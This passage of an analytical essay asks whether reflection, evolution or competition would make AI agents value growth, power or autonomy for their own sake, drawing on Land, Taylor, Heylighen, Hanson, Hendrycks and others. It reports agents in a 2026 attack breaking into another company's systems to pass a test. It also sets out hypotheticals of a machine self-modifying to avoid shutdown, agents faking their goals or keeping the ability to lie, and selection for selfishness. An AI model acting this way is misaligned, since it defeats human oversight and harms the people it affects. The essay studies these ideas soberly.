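- **Second agent:** (2/3)(x/2) + (1/3)y = (1/3)x + (1/3)y

The second total is always two thirds of the first, so the agents rank all plans in the same order. Taylor notes that Arbital's story of aliens who pay for paperclips similarly replaces a desire for paperclips with a belief about payment. She argues that if intelligence affects beliefs, and nobody can cleanly separate beliefs from values, then intelligence probably affects values too. She considers this argument weaker than the one about limited computing power. That seems right, since finding two descriptions that fit the same choices doesn't show that learning more would change what either agent wants.

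Taylor also argues from changes in ontology, an agent's picture of the world. People state goals in terms of such a picture, and more intelligent agents tend to have more accurate ones. She knows of no satisfactory way to translate a goal from an old picture into a new one. She suspects that paperclips seem most natural to care about at roughly human intelligence.

Finally, she argues that thinking reveals symmetries. A woman might believe that she would stop being herself if other atoms replaced her own, then decide that identical arrangements of atoms are equivalent and stop caring which atoms she has. Taylor thinks that people who have thought more about these questions are more likely to accept such conclusions. An agent that valued *its own* expansion might similarly decide that machines run by an identical copy count as much as machines it runs itself. It would still want endless growth,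 but would no longer care whether it or the copy expanded.

As further support, Taylor observes that designs that keep beliefs and values strictly apart may fail when an internal process develops its own goals, which resembles Christiano's worry about large minds. She also observes that human brains don't seem to keep the two apart. But she rejects diagonality, because even an ideally rational agent could start with any of many utility functions and with different beliefs about things it can never test. She guesses that the relation between intelligence and values is only about three degrees from diagonal, though she isn't sure what this number would measure.

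These arguments weaken the strong form of the orthogonality thesis more than the weak one, since Arbital's account already allows that some agent designs suit some goals better than others. A defender could also say that the agent's final goal never changed and that each apparent change was a discovery about what it had wanted all along. But that would not make it easier to predict the agent from the goal it seemed to have at first.

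### Where reflection could lead

In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2018) reviewed four criticisms of the framework: contradictions in goals that refer to themselves, a challenge from physics that he attributed to Max Tegmark, moral realism, and the messiness of human motivation. He judged them "far from conclusive", though strong enough to make the framework's predictions tentative. He also noted that no other framework existed for making such predictions.

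The challenge from physics is the hardest of the four to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on objective morality or on an AI having human doubts. Totschnig reports Tegmark's argument that a truly well-defined goal would have to specify how every particle in the universe should be arranged at a certain time. The expander's trouble with year 1000 shows that an agent may need to reinterpret even "at a certain time".

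In his later paper, Häggström describes an agent's changing goal as a path through a space of possible goals, an idea he credits to Armstrong. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the path can end almost anywhere, whereas all paths end at the same point if the Moral Realism Tall Order holds. There might also be a moderate number of endpoints, in which case designers would need to start the agent near a good one. It's also possible that the path never settles.

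None of these arguments gives a good reason to expect reflection to lead an agent to value growth, autonomy or freedom for their own sake, although some writers think it leads an agent to value intelligence itself. Reflection mainly makes an agent's goals harder to predict, though some goals may be more likely to survive it than others. New physics can leave an agent unsure how to count its machines, but empowerment is defined by the agent's own actions and sensor readings, so an agent that wanted options could keep that goal through most scientific revolutions. Splitting into copies would be harder, because the agent would have to decide whose actions counted. Empowerment's definition makes the goal durable in an agent that already has it, but gives other agents no reason to adopt it.

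An agent that is unsure of its final goals also has more reason to keep its options open, since it doesn't yet know which options it will want. While reconsidering its goals, it might guard its resources and independence as closely as an agent that valued them for their own sake, and it might do so indefinitely if its goals never settled.

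## Evolved agents: whether means turn into ends

Reflection alone gives an agent little reason to start valuing growth, but evolution has produced creatures that seem to value something like it. Natural selection favours whatever spreads genes, yet people want food, friends, status and knowledge for their own sake, and some keep accumulating money or power long after they need more. The philosopher Nick Land infers from this history that a superintelligence would come to want more intelligence above everything else. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, infers from the same history that today's language models have no drive of their own to survive or expand.

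### Tastes that do the work of selection

An animal that ate every berry it found would eventually eat a poisonous one, but a dislike of bitter tastes can save it by making it spit the berry out. Heylighen calls this dislike a "vicarious selector", a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell, because it makes the animal reject a bad choice before natural selection can eliminate the animal. The most primitive selectors respond to what is happening now, such as the pain of a thorn. Later ones let an animal anticipate what will happen, so it can recognize a thorn bush and walk round it.

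An animal doesn't need to know what its tastes are for. It will spit out a harmless berry that is bitter and eat a poisonous one that is sweet. People know that sex evolved for reproduction, but they invented contraception so they could have sex without reproducing. Food and sex have always been final goals for these creatures. Eating helped spread an animal's genes, but the animal never ate in order to reproduce. Selection produced creatures whose final goals happened to be useful, rather than turning something they wanted as a means into an end.

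Heylighen traces the human wish for wealth, power and status to competition over scarce resources, in which the animal at the top of the hierarchy eats first. Most other evolved wants have a stopping point. A thirsty animal, for example, stops drinking when it has had enough. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby, whom Heylighen cites, thought that achieving a goal generally meant keeping many variables within acceptable limits rather than maximizing one. Status has no such limit, because a place at the top depends on what everyone else has. If this is why some human wants are open-ended, an agent that developed without rivals would have less reason to acquire them.

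### Mill on the love of money

In chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill describes how a means can become an end within a single life. He says money is originally no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles, and people want it only for what it buys. But they associate it so closely with those things that many come to want it for itself, and would often rather have it than spend it. Mill adds that this desire can keep growing while the desires that money could satisfy fade. An old miser who saves more each year, even though he needs less, wants his wealth to grow when that growth serves none of his other goals.

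Mill thinks power and fame become ends in the same way. They bring some pleasure directly, but they attract people mainly because they help so much in getting everything else people want. The most general means would then be the most likely to become ends, because people associate them with the most satisfactions. These are largely the things Bostrom expects almost any agent to seek as means.

Mill believed that people ultimately want only happiness, and he explained the miser by saying that money has become part of the miser's happiness. He also distinguished desire from habit, since people sometimes keep doing a thing after they have stopped desiring it. Kokotajlo's Agent-3 gathers resources automatically, which could mean that it wants them for their own sake or that it gathers them out of habit.

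Association doesn't make everyone a miser, though, since most people handle money all the time and still regard it mainly as something to spend. Whether a machine would come to value a means for its own sake depends on how it learns. Many systems trained by reinforcement learning do something similar to what Mill describes, because they learn to assign value to situations that usually lead to reward. A system that kept learning would lower the value it assigned to money once money stopped leading to reward. A language model might not, because, as Heylighen points out, its network stops changing when training ends.

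### Land's inference

Land set out his view in posts on his blog, *Xenosystems*. Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, quotes the central claim: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." Hypertrophy is overgrowth, as when exercise enlarges a muscle. Land thinks that something like this also happens to whole societies, when an economy that people built to meet their needs starts to accumulate resources as an end. Jessica Taylor, who proposed the obliqueness thesis, reviewed a collection of the posts in *Book review* (2024). Drawing on both accounts, one can set out the argument like this:

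1. Every purpose comes from nature, because there is nowhere else for it to come from.
2. Nature makes final values only by exaggerating useful means.
3. The means that are useful for almost any purpose are the drives Omohundro described, such as self-preservation, efficiency and acquiring resources.
4. These drives are therefore the only real final goals.
5. The chief of them is intelligence improving itself, because this improves all the other means. A mind advanced enough to do it will also examine its own values, and won't remain the slave of an arbitrary one.
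6. A mind that ranks anything above thinking will lose to a mind that doesn't.

Pollack regards the first step as a statement of faith but finds the second plausible. Even if both are true, the fourth doesn't follow from them, because the meaning of "useful" changes. In the second step, it means useful for spreading the genes of a particular species in a particular place, while in the third it means useful for almost any goal. A parent's love for a child and a sweet tooth both evolved because they were useful in the first sense, but a paperclip maker would have no use for either. Evolution has turned both narrow, local means and general ones into final values, so its record gives no reason to expect only the general ones to last.

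Machines are also a problem for the second step. If engineers are part of nature, then nature has produced programs whose only objective is to win at Go, and winning at Go isn't an exaggerated form of survival or efficiency. Land could reply that winning was useful to the engineers. But in that sense any goal people give a machine, including making paperclips, starts as a means, so the claim no longer rules anything out.

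### The intelligence pill

Taylor considers "Will-to-Think" Land's best essay on the subject. It starts from a familiar thought experiment in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill. He refuses because he now opposes killing, which illustrates why an agent would protect its goals. Land finds this case too easy because Gandhi knows how the pill will change him. Land instead imagines a pill that would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent and might also change his values in ways he can't foresee. Refusing this pill means trusting something else more than intelligence to work out what to do. Land thinks this position undermines itself because anyone defending it has to use the reasoning they claim not to trust.

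Taylor would take the pill, because she thinks values people have thought about are better than values they haven't. She doesn't apply this view to an ideal expected-utility maximizer, which would already have thought a great deal and might change little with further reflection.

An agent may be willing to take the pill without valuing intelligence for its own sake. Suppose a paperclip maker expects to make a billion paperclips without the pill. With it, the agent would make 100 billion if it kept its goal and none if it lost that goal. It will take the pill if its chance of keeping the goal is above 1 per cent. It would prefer a series of small doses so it could check its goal after each one, but it has no objection to becoming more intelligent. An agent that valued intelligence for its own sake would differ only in accepting the pill at worse odds.

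### The cost of carrying an arbitrary goal

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay that appeared on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, restates Land's case in terms of competition and gives up some of the ground he defended. It accepts that intelligence need not bring human morality, and that a brilliant paperclip maker is possible somewhere among all possible minds. It denies that such an agent is a likely result of realistic training, self-modification and competition. The argument has five steps:

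1. A highly capable agent understands its goal through its own picture of the world, and this picture changes as it learns.
2. An agent with a "thin" goal such as making paperclips has to translate the goal into each new picture. It also has to go on treating the goal as final after learning that it was an accident of training, and to refuse changes that would make its motives more adaptable.
3. This takes effort that an agent which directly values intelligence can save.
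4. Where agents compete, the savings may decide which of them survive.
5. The survivors will therefore tend to have goals that involve intelligence, open options and a better understanding of the world.

The essay compares intelligence with a claw, which helps an animal in one setting while intelligence helps in nearly all of them.

An earlier article, *Instrumental goals equally tractable*, answers the simplest version of this argument by comparing a paperclip maker with an agent that only wants to hoard resources. Both need matter, so both have to explore space, build probes, gather materials, and lay rails for carts carrying titanium. Almost all the difficult thinking goes into problems like these, and it is the same for both agents. They differ in a final check on whether the plan leads to paperclips or to a hoard. Similarly, the best chess programs look for the move that gives the best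 chance of winning. They protect the queen when that helps, rather than having separate parts that always try to protect the queen or control the centre.

The article also discusses a more demanding goal, such as promoting a good life for people, which might take 5 per cent more computation because the agent has to check its plans for harm. The agent could do this extra computation and still be very competent. Building a helper that hoarded resources and never gave them back would be a foolish way to avoid it.

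The April essay anticipates this reply. It grants that a paperclip maker can do science and gather resources without loving either, but says that this doesn't settle which agents would survive repeated changes in their picture of the world. Still, the reply makes the expected difference in competence much smaller, so the essay's argument works only if the remaining disadvantages are large or last a long time.

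Translating a goal probably takes something closer to a fixed amount of resources than a fixed share of what the agent has. If working out what counts as a paperclip took all the computers in one city, it would cripple an agent with one city but use only a millionth of the computing power of an agent with a million cities. The agent could also put the work off. Taylor expects a paperclip maker and an AI that cared about people to agree on nearly everything for perhaps a million years, because both would first want to turn much of the Earth into computers and send probes across the galaxy. Until they began to use what they had gathered, they would only need to store their goals safely and could leave the exact definitions for later.

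Learning that a goal arose by accident need not weaken it either. People who know that their taste for sugar evolved when calories were scarce still like sugar. Pollack responds similarly to Land, saying that if evolution is the source of all his values, he is free to choose his own goals, and he chooses human ones.

Land himself studied a case in which competition left an arbitrary feature in place, the QWERTY keyboard layout. Most keyboards still use it because everyone has already learned it, although Taylor notes that some other layouts are more efficient. Taylor suggests that humanity's influence on a superintelligence might survive in the same way, for example through our languages or network protocols. An agent's early goal might also survive if replacing it would disrupt everything the agent had built around it.

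### Whether intelligence is what selection favours

An agent that valued intelligence directly would also have to decide what its goal meant, since it isn't obvious whether a mind that proves obscure theorems is more intelligent than one that predicts the weather. The essay's argument works better for an agent that values open options, since empowerment would still make sense after most changes in how the agent understood the world. An agent that loved thinking would also keep thinking when it was useless, while one that wanted only the results would stop, like Bostrom's sea squirt.

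Heylighen expects self-improvement to bring diminishing returns, because an agent can't learn much about the world by working on itself. It has to test its ideas and collect new data. If he is right, a mind devoted to improving itself might lose to one that spent more of its time on experiments, mines and power stations. An agent that wanted intelligence only as a means would find it easier to shift its time from self-improvement to this other work.

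In a comment on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a reader points out that ants are very successful without being clever. Software can copy itself very easily and take useful mechanisms from competitors, so selection might favour huge numbers of simple programs that change quickly. A reply says that ants aren't competing with people to control the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. This is a fair answer about ants, but it also shows that the conclusion depends on whether agents are competing for control or to leave the most copies. Intelligence may help an agent win control of a galaxy and still be a poor way to leave the most copies.

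### A singleton with nobody to compete with

According to the essay, the singleton is the strongest objection to its view. An agent with a silly goal needs to win only once, because it can then stop everyone else from competing. The essay's reply is that keeping control would still take great intelligence. A singleton would have to watch for new threats, repair itself, police its own descendants and prepare for dangers it couldn't fully predict.

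This is a good reason to expect a singleton to use intelligence, but a singleton that uses it to protect its paperclips still wants paperclips. Selection can remove a goal only if agents with other goals are there to take over. A singleton that fails to solve a problem may destroy itself, but no wiser agent will replace it if the galaxy is otherwise empty.

Rome and the British Empire each had effective control of a large domain, and both eventually broke up into parts that competed again. Someone who agreed with the essay could cite them as support. But emperors die and their subjects have goals of their own, whereas a singleton made of software could run in many places as copies with the same goal.

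Some of Land's readers expect selection to continue even within a singleton, among the parts of its mind. Parts that seek more influence over the whole would tend to get it. Christiano has a similar worry about large minds. A mind that explored many new designs might also come across and run one that sought power very effectively.

The same readers accept that a mind might avoid this. They call some states "metastable", meaning that they last unless something disturbs them too much, like a ball resting in a hollow halfway up a hill. A singleton could check itself for changes in its goals and restore an earlier version if it found any.

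Backups could make an agent much less likely to lose its goal. An agent that runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of corrupting its goal each year will probably lose it within a thousand years. If it instead keeps three copies, each with that risk, and every year replaces any copy that disagrees with the other two, it loses the goal only if at least two copies fail in the same year. The chance of that is about three in a million each year, so the agent has about a 99.7 per cent chance of keeping the goal for a thousand years. With five copies, it has about a 99 per cent chance of keeping the goal for a million years.

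The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. That is reasonable for radiation damage, but not for a design flaw they all share or an argument that would persuade them all. Backups therefore protect better against accidents than against reflection or a part of the mind that has learned to alter the backups.

Taylor raises a different problem for Land's view that Darwinian processes have no limits that matter to people. Evolution finds good designs slowly. It produced brains, and brains designed watches, which evolution would never have produced directly in any reasonable time. A government that learned well enough could predict what selection would favour and adopt it first, so nobody would gain by breaking away. Such a government could last as a singleton, but its goals would come to follow selection even without a rival forcing it to change. A paperclip maker that had already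 won would have no reason to do the same, because adopting what selection favours would mean making fewer paperclips.

### Human values spread out

Humans are the only known case of evolved drives combined with high general intelligence, and *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* treats them as weak evidence for its view. An alien who saw the Large Hadron Collider would hardly guess that its builders had evolved to collect calories and attract mates. A sceptic might say that a space rocket is only a display of status, like a peacock's tail with better engineering. The essay accepts this and argues that it supports its view, because intelligence extended the original drive beyond its first object, turning the urge to explore the next valley into an effort to map the early universe.

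The essay's own examples, however, show people valuing many different things. People build monasteries, ruin their lives over chess, and care about animals, dead strangers and characters in novels. A few care most about understanding the world, but they are unusual. Taylor recalls a game at Stanford in which she and her friends guessed one another's highest value. The guess for most of them was something like "my family", but for her it was computer science, and she didn't object. She says she has much more of Land's will to think than the average person.

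Human history therefore supports Taylor's obliqueness thesis, that intelligence changes values without making them all the same, better than it supports Land's claim that values converge. Land could reply that much of this variety is a luxury. He thinks relief from harsh selection leads to degeneration, so he might expect chess and monasteries to disappear when competition returns. That could happen, but it is a forecast about future competition, and people's present values are no evidence for it.

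### What would prove the essay wrong

The essay lists five findings that would count against its argument, more than most writing on this subject offers. Some would be easier to use than others.

| Finding | Difficulty in using it |
|---|---|
| More capable models perfectly preserve their training targets through major changes in their picture of the world | An agent could keep a narrow goal that was never its training target |
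| Self-modifying systems protect arbitrary goals and don't drift towards expanding their options | An agent may expand its options only as a means |
| Agents that optimize for intelligence routinely lose to agents with narrow goals in complex environments | The winner may depend on the environment |
| Reflection doesn't tend to unsettle narrow goals in people or AIs | Unsettled goals need not move towards intelligence |
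| A singleton fixes a thin goal in place before selection can act | Nobody could act on the lesson |

The third is the most directly testable. Researchers could put two groups of agents with equal computing power in the same simulated world, reward one group for learning and the other for making some arbitrary product, and see which displaced the other. The essay cites no experiment of this kind. The fifth is a concession, since the essay says such a singleton would make its view much less comforting even if the view were true in the long run.

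### Machines that never had to stay alive

Heylighen agrees with Land that values come from selection, and he also rejects the orthogonality thesis for real minds. But he reaches the opposite conclusion about language models because a different kind of selection shaped them.

Living things constantly rebuild themselves, a process biologists call autopoiesis, or self-production, and they die if it stops. Evolution gave organisms an inner drive to keep it going, which is why a plant short of water grows deeper roots. A language model produces answers for other people and does nothing to maintain itself. Data centre staff supply its electricity, and it would stop if the power failed. Users and developers keep the systems they find useful, and Heylighen thinks this selects for submissiveness. He worries more about AI flattering people than dominating them, because chatbots have encouraged dangerous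 beliefs in some vulnerable people.

This is a strong argument against assuming that anything intelligent must want to live, but it doesn't show that selection for usefulness leaves out every other motive. Some useful work consists of gathering information, money or computing power, and Turner's argument about training applies to systems that people reward for doing such work well. Heylighen also thinks that language models learn human values from text, and that these are mostly decent because authors want their readers' approval. But the same text contains the ambition that worries Marks and colleagues, so a model might learn to love power without having evolved to.

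Heylighen makes one exception, for AI agents that people select for their ability to grow and reproduce independently. Such agents could evolve values of their own that conflict with human ones, and might, for example, compete with people for electricity. He therefore advises against letting AI agents copy themselves, because if the copies varied, selection would favor those that spread best, as it would with an intelligent computer virus.

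### The frame problem

Heylighen's second argument is meant to rule out the paperclip maker altogether. It rests on the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI about how an agent can ignore the countless facts and possibilities that don't matter to its decision. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each turn faces 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences over 60 turns, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. No computer could examine every possibility and pick the best.

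People avoid having to consider every possibility because their many values direct their attention to what is relevant, and language models avoid it by learning from human text which continuations are plausible. Heylighen concludes that an agent which judged everything by a single goal would have no such filter and would face too many possibilities to consider. A broad goal such as removing every obstacle would make the problem worse, because the agent would have to consider termites, rust, sunspots and nesting birds, then the side effects of each remedy, such as the rust that comes from replacing wood with metal.

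The argument works against an agent that examines every possibility, but a capable paperclip maker wouldn't have to. Go has far more possible games than chess, and AlphaGo played it by learning which moves and positions were promising. It used this knowledge only to win at Go. Later programs learned without human games, so an agent's way of picking out what is relevant doesn't have to come from human values. An agent could also remove the most serious obstacles without listing every obstacle, just as a homeowner can install a smoke alarm without imagining every way a fire could start.

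The surviving part of the argument supports the idea that means can become ends. An agent that can't calculate the distant results of every action needs local signs that things are going well, and having more resources or more open options would often be such a sign. If the agent responds to those signs without asking what they are for, it is like the animal that spits out a bitter berry. The frame problem therefore makes it more plausible that an agent would like some means for their own sake, and less plausible that it would be perfectly single-minded. Even a more intelligent agent, which could check its signs against its goals more often, could never check everything.

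### Language models that work for a long time

Heylighen describes a language model as answering a question and then doing nothing until the next one. Between questions there is no activity to disturb, and a deleted conversation has no effect on the model's later behaviour. A model that works on a task for days is a little different, because its own notes and messages become part of its later input. A plan it makes early on can therefore guide what it does much later, although its network stays the same.

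The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful test because hundreds of such agents took part. It supports Heylighen's claim about survival, since some agents were willing to risk ending their own runs to get information for others.

The attack counts against Heylighen's claim about means. He expects a language model to choose only intermediate steps that seem reasonable by ordinary human standards. He accepts that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss, but he thinks training can prevent obvious wrongs like this. The agents broke into another company's systems to try to pass a test, which most people would consider an obvious wrong. A model can take more than its task allows even if it has no drive of its own.

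His exception could also arise without anyone intending it. Suppose a company runs thousands of agents that each pay for their computing power out of what they earn. It shuts down the ones that run out of money and makes slightly altered copies of the ones with the most savings. Nobody has told the agents to survive or expand, but after enough rounds most of those left will be good at accumulating money. Some may save because it keeps them running and working for their customers, and others may want money for its own sake, as Mill's miser does. The company's rule favors both kinds equally as long as they save equally well.

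## One agent among rivals: how competition bears on goals

The company in that example fills up with thrifty agents because it closes down the others. Competition might also give an agent a reason to rewrite its own goals. Bostrom and Omohundro list this among the exceptions to goal preservation. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) work out how far such rewriting could go in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*.

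### A paperclip maker that others can inspect

Their story begins with an experimental machine that is less intelligent than a human and cares only about paperclips. It improves itself until it is roughly as intelligent as a human, which frightens its programmers, who could still turn it off. It thinks of promising to look after them, but it would break the promise once it had nothing to fear, and they would probably realize this. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to its programmers' wishes. Later it gives a third of the weight to the rest of humanity, because people it didn't care about might also turn it off. It still has these new goals when it becomes able to overpower everyone, so it no longer wants to do so.

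Miller and colleagues argue that the old goal can favour such a change, even though the machine could apparently do anything with the old goal that it would do with the new one. Changing the goal is itself an action, and others respond to it. Suppose the machine expects no paperclips if it keeps the old goal and is switched off, and a million if it changes the goal, stays on and divides its efforts. The change is then worth a million paperclips by the old standard.

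An agent will usually have a reason of this kind only if it cares how others treat it and they can at least partly observe its goals. It might show them its code, or let an agreed program inspect the code and report only the goals. Its behavior would also reveal something about its goals, and an agent spread across light years would struggle to coordinate its behavior well enough to hide them. The agent would gain more if it could fake the change in its goals, so its partners will look for evidence that is hard to fake.

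### What the old goal gains

Promises are the simplest case. Suppose Alice can give the paperclip maker enough wire for 1,000 paperclips, and wants steel worth 200 paperclips in return. Once it has the wire, giving her the steel would only mean fewer paperclips, so she expects it to break its promise and keeps the wire. If it first gives itself a strong enough dislike of breaking its word, and she can see this, she hands over the wire and it ends up 800 paperclips ahead. The same dislike makes its threats believable, because failing to carry one out would also break its word.

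A reputation for honesty could achieve some of this, but an agent that can rewrite itself has less to lose by lying, because it can win back trust with another rewrite. Others may also distrust an agent that could make itself honest but hasn't.

Complete honesty can leave an agent worse off, though. Miller and colleagues imagine an agent defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and raids the surrounding fields if it can't tell which it faces. An agent that can't lie will announce a strong castle, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If the agent loses 1,000 paperclips when the castle is destroyed and 100 in a raid, the honest agent loses 500 on average and the known liar loses 100. Judged by its old goal, the agent would then do better to stay able to lie.

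In bargaining, an agent can gain by becoming stubborn. If two agents must agree how to split $100 or get nothing, one that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80, which buys more wire than the $50 from an even split. If both agents made this change, they would get nothing.

Blackmail gives the agent a reason to hate giving in. Suppose someone threatens to destroy 10²⁰ paperclips, and the agent thinks there is one chance in a trillion that the threat is real. The expected loss is 100 million paperclips, so the agent would give up almost that many to prevent it. If everyone knows that the agent never gives in to blackmail, fewer people will threaten it. But blackmail is hard to define, since a barista who withholds a coffee until the customer pays is also making a demand.

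An agent could even benefit from its enemies' hostility. If a paperclip maximizer visibly makes itself hate green paperclips, anyone who later wants to hurt it will make green paperclips, which count toward its original goal as much as any others.

Finally, an agent can adopt part of an ally's goal. A paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker might each give half weight to both products, because an alliance that both can trust will make more of each than they would make separately. But the shared goal can lead an agent to accept a later change that is bad by its original goal. Suppose a third agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips threatens war unless the other two adopt its goal. If they expect 100 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks from a war, and no paperclips but 300 thumbtacks from giving in, their shared goal scores these outcomes at 100 and 150. They give in, and the former paperclip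 maker ends up opposed to paperclips. It could have prevented this by also making itself refuse any later change that was bad by its original goal, but then the thumbtack maker would have had less reason to trust it.

In each of these cases the agent acquires a new final goal because having it is useful. The new goals include keeping promises, resisting pressure and helping allies, but not growth. Wanting to resist pressure for its own sake comes close to valuing autonomy for its own sake. An agent that visibly valued expansion for its own sake would frighten its rivals, so it might have reason to give up that goal.

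Miller and colleagues think a more intelligent agent would understand these games better and so change its goals differently, which would link its goals to its intelligence. By the strong orthogonality thesis they mean that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in *every* environment. They accept that each combination is possible in some environment, for example where the agent is so powerful that it can ignore what others think. Arbital's strong form is a different claim, about whether an odd goal makes an agent less capable.

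### When a slight disadvantage is fatal

The pressure is greatest in what Miller and colleagues call a hyper-competitive environment. Many agents with the same technology compete for resources they need to survive, and they fail to coordinate to reduce the competition. Each must be at least as competitive as its neighbours.

Suppose these agents meet in pairs and can cooperate reliably only if each can see from the other's goals that it intends to cooperate. Each puts a fraction *p* of the weight in its utility function on influencing others and the rest on its original goals. If a higher *p* brings in more resources, an agent at 0.50 loses to one at 0.51, which loses to one at 0.52, and so on until the survivors are close to 1. The agents could agree on a ceiling for *p*, but one might exceed it and show its new goals only to a neighbour it wanted to impress.

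The survivors might end up with nearly the same utility function, though Miller and colleagues stress that this is only a possibility. The best goal may depend on what goals others have. Suppose an aggressive agent gains 10 when it meets a passive one, which gets nothing. Two passive agents get 5 each, and two aggressive ones lose 10 each by fighting. Aggressive agents do better than passive ones when they make up less than a third of the population and worse when they make up more, so both kinds persist.

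Miller and colleagues also expect a former paperclip maker to keep some concern for paperclips, because it would probably have ruled out changes that led to fewer of them. This is hard to reconcile with an environment in which the slightest disadvantage is fatal, unless the concern puts the agent at almost no disadvantage.

### Speed at the frontier

Competition can also select for expansion when no one can observe anyone else's goals. *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), models a wave of colonists spreading from star to star. The first "seed" to reach a star keeps it and grows into a colony, which later builds and launches more seeds, many of which are destroyed on the way. The colonists choose how long to stay, how fast their seeds fly and how tough to make them.

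If some colonists at the front could travel faster and still maintain their numbers, their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. Eventually, the front consists of colonists who move at the highest average speed anyone can sustain.

Even a small delay can lose the lead. Suppose the stars are 10 light years apart and seeds fly at half the speed of light, so each trip takes 20 years. Colonists who stay 30 years at each star advance at an average of a fifth of the speed of light. A second group stays 35 years, spending five of them on art. After 50,000 years the first group is 10,000 light years out, and the second is about 900 light years behind, among stars whose resources others have mostly taken.

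Spending resources on art would set colonists back just as much as spending time on it. Hanson finds that on average only one of the seeds launched from each star at the front survives to found another colony, because colonists use any surplus to go faster. If a lineage diverted 1 per cent of its seeds' resources to something else, it would average about 0.99 surviving seeds per colony. After 1,000 hops its expected numbers would be about 1/23,000 of what they had been. It could avoid dying out by slowing down, but then it would fall behind its rivals.

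The result depends on several assumptions:

- Colonists' values vary or can change.
- Each colony is free to act on its own values.
- Nobody can enforce a claim to a star before landing there.
- The wave travels far enough for selection to take effect before it meets another.

Hanson defends the third by pointing out that seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light would be hard to police. If someone could reserve stars for slower settlers, haste would lose much of its advantage. In a later article, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he says that the mix of "personalities" among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

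The fourth assumption is partly about the number of generations. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops and so go through many generations, while settlers who sent probes very long distances would go through few. After five hops, the lineage that diverts 1 per cent would still have about 95 per cent of its expected numbers.

Hanson concludes that colonists at the front would come to value mainly whatever keeps them there. But his model selects colonists by their behavior, and a paperclip maker could behave the same way for a different reason. Colonists in a hurry would leave behind resources that yield returns slowly, which Hanson compares to the thick trunks left by a wildfire that burns the kindling. A paperclip maker could launch its seeds as early as anyone else, then turn those remaining resources into paperclips. As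 long as this took nothing from the seeds, selection at the front would not disfavor it.

### Selfish machines and tame ones

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) expects similar selection much sooner, among AI systems that companies and armies use against their rivals. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems can meet all three conditions because developers make many different systems, build new ones from old ones, and imitate whatever succeeds. Hendrycks expects many AI systems rather than a single dominant one, partly because specialized systems can suit different users and a varied group usually makes better decisions.

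Hendrycks argues that selection tends to produce selfishness. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous rival tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options and will generally do better. He also argues that companies that keep humans in charge of every decision will lose to those that don't, so people will gradually hand over bank accounts, hiring and the design of the next generation of AI. He acknowledges that unprecedented coordination could prevent this.

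Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at others' expense, whatever the agent wants. A lion that kills a rival's cubs is selfish in this sense, though it has no plan to spread its genes. An AI system could also be selfish and want only to sell cars. So even if Hendrycks is right, it doesn't follow that these systems would value growth as an end.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that his three conditions also hold for dogs. In *The Selfish Machine?*, they point out that breeders have produced many gentle, obedient breeds by preventing aggressive dogs from reproducing. The result depends on who controls reproduction and what they select for. Companies still decide which AI systems to copy and which to drop, so on this view the systems are domesticated. That doesn't make them safe, since people also breed dogs to fight. But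 even ruthless competition needn't favour selfishness. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators insist on it.

An AI system that understood how people were selecting it could hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich object that this assumes the system is already selfish. Their objection answers the claim that selection alone would create selfishness. It is less reassuring if training can produce a love of power by accident, as Kokotajlo and Turner think, because people can't remove a trait they don't see.

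Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that "went feral", copying themselves and competing without supervision, could evolve a drive to dominate. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection comes from an open environment. Boudry thinks they overstate how close AI is to ecosystem scenarios. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they invoke the precautionary principle, that a lack of certainty is no reason to delay preventing serious harm. Boudry rejects that principle as a general guide but, in *What Does AI Want?*, supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) ask for measurable criteria so that regulators can tell when a system has become able to evolve.

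### Spending now or later

Hanson and Hendrycks both expect agents with other concerns to lose ground to agents without them. Suppose two groups start with equal resources. The builders reinvest all their income and grow by 10 per cent each period, while the artists spend some of theirs on art and grow by 9 per cent. After *n* periods, the artists' share of the total is 1.09ⁿ / (1.09ⁿ + 1.10ⁿ).

| Periods | Artists' share if they spend as they go | Artists' share if they postpone spending |
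|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 29% | 50% |
| 500 | 1% | 50% |

After 500 periods, the artists in the middle column own about five billion billion times what they started with. Their small share matters if the builders can take it from them, or if both groups are dividing a fixed stock of stars.

In the last column, the artists still care only about art, but they put off making any, reinvest everything and grow as fast as the builders. When the race is over, they can spend half of everything on art. Any patient agent can do the same, whatever it values, by working out what its most competitive rival would do and doing that. Competition then determines how agents behave during the race, but has no effect on which values survive it. This is the main argument against expecting rivalry to turn growth into a final goal, and it also applies to Land's claim that a mind which values intelligence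 above everything will beat one that doesn't.

### Where copying a rival fails

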